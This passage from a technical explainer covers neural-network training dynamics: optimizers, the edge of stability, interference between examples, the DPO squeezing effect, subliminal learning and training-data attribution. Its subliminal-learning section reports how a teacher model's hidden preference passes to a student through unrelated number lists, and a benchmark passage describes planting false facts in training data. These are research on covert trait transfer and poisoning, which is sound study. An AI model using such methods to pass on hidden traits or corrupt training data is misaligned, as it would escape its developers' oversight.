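where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared gradient components and D is the average curvature along the step. The loss falls only if D is below 2/η. For the four-weight network at a rate of 0.05, D is about 9 and the limit is 40. At a rate of 0.5, D is about 7.5, but the limit is only 4, so the loss rises.

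### Mini-batches

Computing the exact gradient of the average loss would require running every training example through the network before each update. Training programs instead estimate it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose the gradient for some weight averages 0.1 over all the examples, with a standard deviation of 1 across examples. The average over a batch of 100 then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about one batch in six gives an estimate with the wrong sign. A batch of 10,000 would almost never do so, but it would take a hundred times as much computation. Up to a point, many noisy updates make more progress than a few accurate ones for the same amount of computation.

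Batch noise is the most common reason for a training loss to rise. Some batches are harder than others, and an update that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the rest. The noise also keeps the weights from settling, because near the bottom of the curve ½Sx² the full gradient is almost zero but the batch gradients are not. If the gradient noise has standard deviation σ and the learning rate η is well below 2/S, the resulting jitter in x adds about ησ²/4 to the loss, so halving the learning rate halves the extra loss. This is one reason to lower the rate during training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes this practice as typical for language models.

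### How optimizers turn gradients into movement

Plain gradient descent ties each weight's movement to the current gap. The optimizers that train large networks loosen this tie in several ways.

Momentum replaces the gradient g with a running average m:

m = β · old m + (1 − β) · g

new w = w − ηm

With β = 0.9, a common setting, a gradient contributes 10% of its value to the current update, 9% to the next, 8.1% to the one after, and so on. Most of an update therefore comes from gaps measured on earlier batches with earlier weights. If a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then switches to −1, the weight keeps moving in its old direction for six more updates. But averaging partly cancels noise and back-and-forth movements. Momentum also raises the limit on the curvature. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) gives this limit as 38/η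 at β = 0.9, compared with 2/η without momentum.

Adam keeps a second running average r, of the squared gradient, and divides by its square root:

m = β₁ · old m + (1 − β₁) · g

r = β₂ · old r + (1 − β₂) · g²

new w = w − η · m̂ / (√r̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so m̂ and r̂ are m and r scaled up to correct for this. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first step m̂ is g and r̂ is g², so the weight moves by η times g/|g|, or ±η. In the four-weight network, the gradients were −1, −0.5, −2 and +2, but Adam's first step with a rate of 0.05 moves every weight by 0.05. Making the gap a thousand times larger would not change that step, because only the signs of the gradients matter.

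On later steps, how far a weight moves depends mainly on how consistent its gradient has been. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves by the full η each step. Another weight's gradients might be a thousand times larger but alternate between +1 and −1. With β₁ = 0.9, its average m is only about 0.05 in size, so it moves about a nineteenth as far.

Weight decay shrinks weights even when the output matches the target, so a weight keeps its size only if gradient updates offset the decay. The usual form, in the optimizer AdamW, subtracts a further ηλw from each weight at every update, where λ is a small constant. Suppose again that w₂ in the small network is −0.25, so that its hidden unit outputs 0 and its gradient is zero. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, weight decay still shrinks w₂ by 0.5% per update and halves it in about 140 updates.

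Muon, introduced in 2024, treats all the weights between two layers as one matrix. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) reduces it to three lines:

M = β · old M + G

U = NS(M)

new W = W − ηU

Here G is the matrix of gradients and NS is the Newton–Schulz procedure. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the procedure makes these strengths nearly equal. According to *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), the program scales the matrix down and then repeats a calculation five times, each time turning a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After the fifth repetition, strengths of 0.99, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70.

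Patterns that many examples share produce stronger components in the gradient than rare patterns do, but Muon moves the weights about equally far along both. This makes each weight's movement depend on the gradients of other weights in the same matrix. Suppose a matrix of four weights has gradients of 1 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Making the components exactly equal in strength changes these values to 0.89 and 0.45 in the top row and −0.45 and 0.89 in the bottom row. Subtracting η times these values raises the bottom-left weight by 0.45η, even though its own gradient is zero.

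Adam and AdamW were the standard optimizers for about a decade. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that all the highest-scoring language models whose optimizer is public used AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, with Muon and its variants well ahead. *Gram Newton-Schulz* names Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as examples. Muon needs fewer updates than AdamW to reach a given loss, but each update takes longer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model trained with Muon, cites earlier work in which Muon achieved comparable performance with about half of AdamW's training computation. Most models combine the two. In the arrangement *BMuon* (2026) describes, AdamW still updates the biases, the output layer and the weights that represent individual tokens.

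### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-workers reported that choosing a learning rate below the limit 2/S usually does not make a neural network's loss fall at every update, even when training on the full batch removes the noise. The sharpness S changes as the weights move, and it tends to grow until the limit has fallen to the chosen learning rate.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow one such run closely. They trained a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They used the full batch, squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit on the sharpness at 200. The run went as follows:

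1. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 around step 2,900. Researchers call this rise progressive sharpening.
2. The weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time.
3. The swings grew large enough for the loss to go up.
4. The sharpness then dropped quickly below 200, and the swings shrank.
5. The sharpness rose again, and the cycle repeated.

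Around step 3,600, the curvature in a second direction also reached 200, and the weights began to oscillate along both directions. For the rest of the run, the sharpness stayed close to the limit, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Cohen's group named this regime the edge of stability.

The formula of Islamov and colleagues implies that if the loss first falls steadily and then starts to go up and down while the gradient stays above zero, the average curvature along the steps must start below 2/η and end up fluctuating around it. The formula does not explain why the curvature grows, or why training recovers instead of blowing up. Islamov and colleagues saw the same pattern with a method that moves every weight equally far, as Adam's first step does, and with spectral descent, the method underlying Muon, once they measured curvature in a way suited to each.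 For such methods, however, Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that when curvature exceeds the limit, training can still converge from some starting points while diverging from others.

### Why the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Cohen and colleagues credit the explanation of the recovery to a 2023 paper by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Let w̄ be the middle of the oscillation, u the steepest direction and x the current displacement along it, so that the weights are at w̄ + xu. The program computes the gradient at this point, where it is approximately

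∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, so ∇S is the list of rates at which the sharpness changes with each weight. The three terms have different effects:

- ∇L(w̄) is the gradient at the middle of the oscillation, and following it lowers the loss in the ordinary way.
- xSu pushes the weights back across the middle. When S is above 2/η the push overshoots by more than x, so the swings grow. The term changes sign with x, so over a full swing it roughly cancels.
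- ½x²∇S contains x², which is positive on both sides, so it doesn't cancel. Each update subtracts η times this term and so moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

The last term arises because the loss at a displacement of x includes ½Sx², which can be lowered by lowering S. This effect grows stronger as the swings get larger. The classical analysis leaves it out because it approximates the loss by a curve of constant curvature, for which ∇S is zero. The argument is called third-order because a change in curvature is a third derivative of the loss.

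A loss with two weights is enough to show the cycle:

L = ½yx² − 0.01y

This is a simplified form of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, who adds two terms to make the oscillation start and die down more as it does in real networks. The curvature in the x direction is y, so y plays the part of the sharpness. While x is close to zero, the loss falls as y rises, and this is the progressive sharpening. The two updates are

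new x = (1 − ηy)x

new y = y − η(½x² − 0.01)

With η = 0.3, the limit on y is 6.67. Suppose y has reached 7 and x is 0.2. The next values of x are −0.22 and 0.242, while y falls to 6.997 and then 6.993. The change in y depends on x², so y falls whether x is positive or negative. After 16 updates, the size of x has grown to 0.58 and the loss has risen from 0.07 to 1.06. But y has dropped to 6.64, which is below the limit, so the swings in x start to shrink. Once they are small enough, y begins to rise again.

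### Central flows

The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when several directions are at the limit at once. Cohen and colleagues therefore model the average path of the weights. Averaging the gradient over the swings removes the term that changes sign and leaves

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². They call the path that follows this equation a central flow. Below the limit there is no oscillation, σ² is zero, and the path is ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, known as gradient flow. At the limit, only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness from either rising further or falling away:

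σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The top of the fraction measures how fast lowering the loss raises the sharpness, and the bottom measures how strongly the swings push the sharpness back down. In the two-weight example, σ² is 0.02, so the swings are about 0.14 on either side.

Equivalently, the central flow removes from each movement the part that would push the sharpness above 2/η. The remaining movement still points downhill, so the loss along the average path never rises. The measured loss is higher because the actual weights bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along the floor. With one direction at the limit, this difference averages σ²/η. If the swings grow, the measured loss can rise even while the loss along the average path falls.

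A higher learning rate moves the weights faster but, through the limit 2/η, also confines them to flatter regions. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore end up with different networks if their learning rates differ.

Cohen and colleagues also studied two adaptive optimizers, which set their own step sizes: RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a simplified version with one step size for all the weights. In the simplified version, larger swings produce larger gradients, which shorten the steps, and the step size settles on average at 2/S, the largest stable value. Once training is at the edge, raising the learning rate lengthens the steps only indirectly, by making the swings larger, which steers the weights into flatter regions where longer steps are possible. When the researchers removed this steering from the equations, the loss fell more slowly in the long run.

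### How well the predictions hold

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six kinds of network, using small image and sorting tasks and two loss formulas. In most runs, the weights they predicted with central flows stayed close to the real ones over thousands of steps, while gradient flow's predictions drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. In the Vision Transformer run, central flows also predicted the average size of the swings in each of three directions, although the swings looked erratic.

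A central flow is less accurate at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinearities such as the ReLU. It is often more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Simulating a central flow takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks. The derivation is informal, and in its original form it covers only full-batch training without momentum.

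Some evidence suggests that similar dynamics occur in more realistic training. In mini-batch experiments reported in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), raising the limit partway through a run by changing the optimizer's settings allowed the curvature to start rising again, unless training had nearly finished. Sharpness is impractical to compute directly for large language models, so *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* measures how much the predictions of five models change when random noise is added to their weights. By this measure, sharpness grew during training, as expected if a falling learning rate keeps raising the limit.

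The largest remaining gap in the theory is the cause of progressive sharpening. Central flows describe what happens when the sharpness reaches the limit, but not why it rises. According to the review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mathematicians have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) offers one possible cause, an imbalance in the label noise, in a model that can be solved exactly, but that model does not produce an edge of stability.

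### Newer models of the oscillation

Work from 2026 addresses several of these limits. Berthier asks whether the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent in some setting. He considers a loss with a steep valley and a much weaker slope along its floor, where ε measures the strength of that slope. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The weights cross the valley at every update, the swings grow and shrink over roughly 1/√ε updates, and the average position drifts along the valley over roughly 1/ε updates. If ε is 0.0001, these timescales are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 updates. The slow drift is the central flow. Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong support, because his method does not bound the error, and he notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

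Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, keeps the growing and shrinking of the swings in the model. His three equations track the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x, which follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

When the sharpness first passes the limit, the swings are tiny and take time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots. Once the swings are large enough to push it back, they do so abruptly and the loss spikes. Edge Flow reproduces this overshoot, while a central flow holds the sharpness at the limit from the start. In Marion's tests on a small network, taking smaller steps for the centre suppressed the spikes, as did starting with slightly larger swings. He suggests that a little noise along the steepest direction might stabilise large training runs, but he has not tested this at scale.

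Regis and Chewi connect the central flow to their own earlier model, rod flow, which treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod. They derive both from a single formula and show that the models average over different lengths of time. Rod flow averages only over the jump from one side to the other at each update, while the central flow also averages over the slower growth and decay of the swings. The same formula gave them central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW. They tested the models on three networks with roughly 30,000 to 157,000 weights. With Adam at its usual settings, both kinds of flow stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the real path than a model without oscillations on two of the networks, and about six times closer on the third. The models now cover training with momentum, but they still apply only to full-batch training, and nobody has proved how closely they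 track the real weights.

### Movement that cancels

At the edge of stability, much of a weight's movement in one step is reversed in the next. In the two-weight example, x swings 0.14 to either side, so each update moves it by 0.28. Over 100 updates, it travels a distance of 28 and ends where it began. Cohen and colleagues found something similar in the Vision Transformer run. The squared size of the gradient was much smaller along the central flow than at the actual weights, because most of the gradient at any one step pointed across the valley and cancelled over time. Marion likewise notes that the large displacements of two consecutive steps almost cancel.

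The steepest direction combines many weights, so each of them swings back and forth. The latest rise or fall in such a weight may reflect only which side of the valley the network is on. Batch noise adds more movement that averages out, and momentum mixes in gradients from earlier steps. A weight's average over many updates therefore shows where training is moving it better than any single change does. The network's outputs can swing too. Cohen and colleagues show a case where the prediction on one example jumps erratically during training but changes smoothly along the central flow.

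## What happens to the network's other answers when one gap is narrowed?

All of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so an update that narrows the gap on one example also changes the output on others. A linear model with two weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the output for the input (1, 1) falls short of its target by 1. With the loss ½(f − t)², the gradient is the gap times the input, so one update with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 to both weights. The new weights change the outputs for other inputs too.

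| Input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.2 |
| (1, 0) | +0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.1 |

Each change equals −η times the gap times the dot product of the two inputs. Whether the change helps depends on the other input's target. If the output for (−1, 0) was also too low, the update has lowered it further, an effect researchers call interference.

### Gradient similarity

In a network, the rates at which the output changes with each weight take the place of the inputs. For the four-weight network described earlier, an input of 2 gives rates of 1, 0.5, 2 and −2 for v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂. An input of 1 gives 0.5, 0.25, 1 and −1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives

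0.5 + 0.125 + 2 + 2 = 4.625

This number is the gradient similarity of the two inputs, also known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a gap of −1 on the input 2 and a learning rate of 0.05, it gives a predicted rise of 0.231 in the output for the input 1. The actual rise is 0.234. For an input of −1, both hidden units output 0 and all four rates are zero, so the update doesn't change the network's output.

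Gradient similarity depends on the current weights as well as the inputs. In a particular network, training on one photograph may therefore have little effect on the answer for another that looks similar to a person, but a large effect on the answer for an unrelated one.

### The A·K·G decomposition

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this calculation to networks with a softmax output. If the network trains on an example u, the change in its log-probabilities on another example o is

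Δ ln p(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G is the gap on the trained example, K is the gradient similarity, and A accounts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. The formula follows in three steps:

1. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the logits is the gap G. Let Jᵤ be a table of the rates at which each logit on example u changes with each weight. By the chain rule, the update changes the weights by −ηJᵤᵀG.
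2. The logits on example o change with the weights at the rates in a similar table, Jₒ. They therefore change by −ηJₒJᵤᵀG, and K is the product JₒJᵤᵀ. It has one entry for each pair of logits.
3. The log-probability of answer i is zᵢ − ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). If the logits change by Δz, it changes by Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ. A is the matrix that subtracts this weighted average, with p taken from the output on example o.

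For instance, suppose the trained example is the earlier one, with output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and gap G = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and that ηK multiplies every entry of G by 0.1. The logits on the other example then change by (−0.07, 0.08, −0.01). K multiplies every entry by the same number when only the last layer is trainable, and that number is the dot product of the two examples' last hidden-layer activities.

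If the output there is also (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the weighted average of these logit changes is −0.034, and the log-probabilities change by (−0.036, 0.114, 0.024). The third answer becomes more probable even though its logit fell, because the first answer's logit fell further. If the network instead already gives the second answer a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the same logit changes shift the log-probabilities by (−0.148, 0.002, −0.088), so the probability of the nearly certain second answer hardly changes.

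The formula also covers other training methods if the gap is replaced with each method's signal at the logits. When the training answer is text, the effects of all its tokens add up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to an answer's first token to keep the calculation manageable.

### What the formula assumes

Like the gradient, the formula is accurate only for small steps, and only if the network's outputs change smoothly with its weights. It also assumes plain gradient descent. For Adam, the sum in K would have to include the separate step size for each weight, and Ren leaves momentum to future work.

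Predicting the effect of many updates also requires assuming that K keeps roughly the same ranking. If training on one example affects a second example more than a third, it should continue to do so. This is a weaker assumption than that K stays constant, which some theories of very wide networks make. Ren tested the ranking assumption on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pattern was messy for about the first 30 passes through the data. After that, K still changed considerably in size, but its ranking across digits was fairly stable.

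Ren measures the size of K by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This shows how strongly one example affects another, but not whether the effect is helpful, because the value is never negative.

In the digit experiment, an update on one image affected similar images more than dissimilar ones. After one update on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to "4" on that image. On an image of a 9 it also gave a higher probability to "4", the wrong answer. On an image of a 0 its output hardly changed. Ren used a large learning rate to make these differences visible. With continued training, confusion between similar digits built up in the network's predictions, then gradually disappeared as training converged.

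### Mislabelled examples and the zig-zag path

Influence from other examples can help when a label is wrong. Ren generated data from three overlapping clusters, for which he could calculate the true probability of each class, and tracked a four-layer network's output on individual examples. On easy examples, the output went straight to the label. On an example whose label was improbable given its position, the output followed what Ren calls a zig-zag path, moving first towards the true probabilities and then towards the wrong label.

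A made-up case with two possible answers shows why the output for a mislabelled example can move first towards the true answer and later towards the wrong label. Suppose the example has ten correctly labelled neighbours, and training on each one affects its output half as strongly as training on the example itself. At the start, the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so every gap is 0.5. The neighbours push the output towards the true answer with a combined strength of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while the wrong label pushes it back with a strength of only 0.5. Later, the network gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 on all eleven examples. The neighbours' gaps have shrunk to 0.05 and their combined push to 0.25, but the mislabelled example's gap has grown to 0.95, so the wrong label now has the stronger push.

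A network can therefore give better answers partway through training than the labels it is learning from. Ren found similar paths in an image classifier, though the noise meant he had to average its outputs over time to see them. He then stopped a network's training early and used its averaged outputs as targets for a second network. With 20% of the labels randomly changed in a set of small images, the second network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 40.8%, compared with 30.5% for ordinary training. With no labels changed, the gain was smaller, from 57.0% to 59.3%. In similar tests on other images, the advantage also faded when very many labels were wrong, because neighbouring examples were then unreliable too.

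### Borrowed answers in language models

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned language models with roughly 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. For 500 of these questions, they tracked the probability the models assigned to various other texts as answers.

The probability of the correct training answer rose throughout. The probability of its paraphrases rose at first, because their gradients were similar to those of the training answer, but later fell. As the gap on the training answer shrank, training on it did less to raise the probability of its paraphrases, while its own growing probability left less for all other answers. Scrambled versions of the answers had gradients with little similarity to those of the training answer, and their probability fell from the start.

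Answers to other questions in the training set behaved differently. The training answer to question B kept becoming more probable as a reply to question A. Its probability rose because it resembled the answer to A and because the network was also trained directly on question B, which had a larger effect when the two questions were alike.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to another. Ren cites a possible case in which a model imported a nonexistent function called "fscore" from a real programming library, perhaps because the name appears near the library's name in online discussions. The experiment supports the first part of this explanation, the rise in probability, but it doesn't show how often the models would write the borrowed text, because the researchers supplied each answer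 and measured its probability token by token.

### The squeezing effect

Preference training and reinforcement learning also lower the probability of some answers. If an answer is already improbable, lowering its probability further mostly changes the probabilities of other answers.

Suppose there are four possible answers, and training lowers the probability of one by reversing the usual cross-entropy update. Each logit then changes by c(p − t), where t is 1 for the penalised answer and 0 for the others, and c combines the learning rate with the gradient similarity. The table below uses c = 1.

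| Answer | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalising D raises the logits of the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, so A's logit rises by 0.9, B's by 0.06 and C's by 0.03. After softmax, A's probability is 0.057 higher. Less than 0.009 of this gain comes from D. The rest comes from B and C, which each lose more than half their probability even though only D was penalised. Penalising A instead spreads its lost probability over the other three answers.

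Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They show that, in a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer, the penalised answer always loses probability and the most probable remaining answer always gains it. The other answers tend to lose more probability when the output is already concentrated on one answer and when the penalised answer is very improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in logistic regression with several classes, which has no hidden layers, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

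The effect may explain why long DPO training can make even the preferred answers less probable. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model normally and then switched to DPO. The probability of nearly every answer they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. Only the text they built by taking the model's most probable token at each position became more probable, and that text need not be grammatical. Ren suggests that this concentration of probability makes models more likely to get stuck repeating phrases.

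Where DPO's two pushes cancel, the squeezing disappears too. Ren reports that Razin and co-workers therefore objected that this one-step analysis can't account for a whole training run. Ren replies that the pushes stop cancelling after the first word that differs between the two responses. He tested this on a toy model that predicted which of 16 tokens would follow the current one. Training on random sequences with only upward pushes flattened its output probabilities. Adding equally strong downward pushes on other random sequences made the probabilities more concentrated.

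*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that preferred answers may also fall because of "semantic spillover", in which the effects of different training examples interfere. In its experiments, a step on one pair of answers raised the preferred answer, lowered the rejected one and barely affected unrelated answers. Spillover should depend on how similar the answers are, whereas squeezing affects improbable answers of any kind. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, scrambled texts that resembled neither answer also fell much faster under DPO than under ordinary fine-tuning. Spillover between similar answers can't easily explain that, but both effects could contribute to the fall in preferred answers.

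If squeezing is the problem, it should help to penalise answers the model is likely to give, as in the table's last column. Ren suggests this is one reason DPO often works better on answers freshly sampled from the model. For a fixed set of answers, he and Sutherland first fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. Zhang and colleagues instead weaken the push on improbable rejected answers, as described earlier.

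### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists also came to prefer owls.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a preference for cats and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose a cat in 3.1% of 2,000 responses. After fine-tuning on number lists from the biased teacher, the student chose a cat in 91.1%. A control student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher did so in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers was not enough to create the preference.

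The linear model from the beginning of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights of (0, 0), and the teacher's update on (1, 1) moves its weights to (0.1, 0.1). The student is never trained on (1, 1), only to copy the teacher's output for (1, 0), which is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first update raises w₁ by 0.01, which also raises its output for (1, 1) by 0.01. If the student were trained to copy the output for (1, −1) instead, it would learn nothing, because both models already output 0 there.

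Cloud and co-workers proved a general version for one small step. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights from the shared starting point, and let J hold the rates at which the copied outputs change with the weights. The teacher's copied outputs have moved by about Jd, so the student's gap, with the squared-error loss, is −Jd. Its first update is therefore ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this update and d is

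d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student's first update never moves it away from the teacher. If d came from a single small gradient step on the teacher's task, the student's update also lowers the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged, up to errors that shrink with the step size.

The proof has three main conditions:

- Both networks start from the same weights. Otherwise the same change to a given weight can have different effects in the two networks.
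- The steps are small enough for J to stay nearly constant.
- The copied outputs reveal some of the teacher's change, so that Jd isn't zero.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, stress that the theorem covers only the first update, so later ones may not stay aligned. In their tests on small networks, the student at first improved as the teacher moved further from the shared start, then got worse. The third condition matters too. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students copy only its outputs for handwritten digits. A small fully connected student acquired about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion. Students with a convolutional design, which looks at small patches of the image, acquired almost none.

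Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared starting weights. They trained a teacher to recognise digits and gave it a few extra outputs that its training ignored. Students then learned to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, compared with 9.52% for a student with different starting weights, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When they froze the layers shared by the digit outputs and the extra outputs, accuracy was 8.37%, the same as without any training. Individual updates helped with digits only weakly and inconsistently, but the improvement accumulated over many steps.

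### How general is subliminal learning?

The theorem applies less neatly to language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher its preference through a written instruction. The teacher's weights were the same as the student's, so there was no change d for the theorem to apply to.

Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts weight changes to a limited number of directions, called the rank. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but was weaker at higher and lower ranks, and the effect disappeared when all the weights could change without this restriction. The effect also depended on the hidden instructions given to the student. When the researchers removed the standard instruction after training, the wolf preference at rank 32 was only 12.9%.

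In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute both the role of LoRA and the need for a shared start. They observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, with ordinary gradient descent. They also ran thousands of experiments with different teacher-student pairs. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those runs.

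| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, although transfer from number lists was usually far weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

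Some of the signal may lie in the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher began a list with it. In Pythia models, the new lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer, but in another family, OLMo, they produced 5–36%. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. It argues that the teacher behaves like a random network when it writes the lists, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can pick up the pattern. This explanation may hold for some larger models, but it doesn't fit the Pythia results.

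Transfer is easier to explain when the student sees the teacher's full list of probabilities, because the list includes animal names even where the text mentions no animals. In this setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that were the same model as their teachers. When they limited training to the teacher's ten most probable tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, but some remained when the student and teacher were the same model.

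### Which training examples caused an answer?

The same mathematics can be used to trace an answer back to the training examples that influenced it, which researchers call training-data attribution. The ideal test is to remove an example, retrain the network and see how the answer changes, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For n training examples, the predicted change in the loss on a test example z′ after removing a training example z is

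(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The formula resembles gradient similarity, but H⁻¹ takes account of the other examples. In directions where the loss is flat, they hold the weights in place only weakly, so removing one example moves the weights further.

For example, if a model that gives the same output for every input is trained with squared error on targets of 1, 2 and 6, it outputs their average, 3. Removing the 6 would change the output to 1.5, but the influence function's linear estimate gives 2. With 100 examples, the estimated change would be within 1% of the true one. Influence functions are harder to apply to neural networks, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and the Hessian, H, is far too large to compute in full.

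TracIn, which Pruthi and co-workers introduced in 2020, adds up effects during training instead:

score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

The sum runs over the updates that used z, with gradients taken at the network's weights at the time of each update. Each term is the first-order estimate of how much that update lowered the loss on z′. In the opening example, suppose the outputs for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) had both been 1 too low. The update on (1, 1) would then score +0.1 for (1, 0), where it lowered the loss, and −0.1 for (−1, 0), where it raised it. In practice, programs use a few saved copies of the network to compute the sum.

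TracIn scores a training example by the effect its updates had when they were made, which can differ from the effect of removing the example. If five examples state the same fact, all five may score highly, yet removing any one may change almost nothing because the others remain. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that picking the examples with the highest individual scores ignores such interactions.

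### Checking attributions by retraining

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the network on many random subsets of the data and record its output on a test example each time. For each subset, they also add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, averaged over test examples. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relationship.

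Retraining on the same data gives varying results because the starting weights and batch order are random. If this randomness caused half the variation in the retrained outputs, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71 with the individual results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore corrects the score for this randomness.

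The most accurate method in these sources is MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It differentiates the loss on a test example backwards through the whole training run, including the effect of each update on all later ones. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), its scores predict almost perfectly how changes to the training data will affect that loss. Tracing the whole run for many answers takes a lot of computation, so the 2026 paper proposes ways to estimate their scores from a limited number of such calculations.

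*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that accurate predictions for random subsets don't guarantee that a method will find the few examples someone is looking for, and finds that redundant examples and distractors make attribution worse. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, tests the search more directly by planting false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removes the ten examples a method ranks highest for each planted entity and retrains the model. Attribution methods lowered the rate of false answers more than simpler baselines did.

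Attribution can also find wrong labels. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) looks for them in MNIST by ranking digits on self-influence, the estimated effect of each example on its own loss. A mislabelled digit tends to rank highly because similar digits push the network towards a different answer, so the network would be unlikely to learn the wrong label without that example.

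## Can a fall in error be credited to individual weights?

Training-data attribution divides a change in the loss among the training examples. Dividing it among the weights requires more than knowing how far each one moved, because the effect of moving one weight depends on the values of the others. This is true even though an update consists only of changes to weights, and a program can record each change exactly.

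### What a causal claim about one weight means

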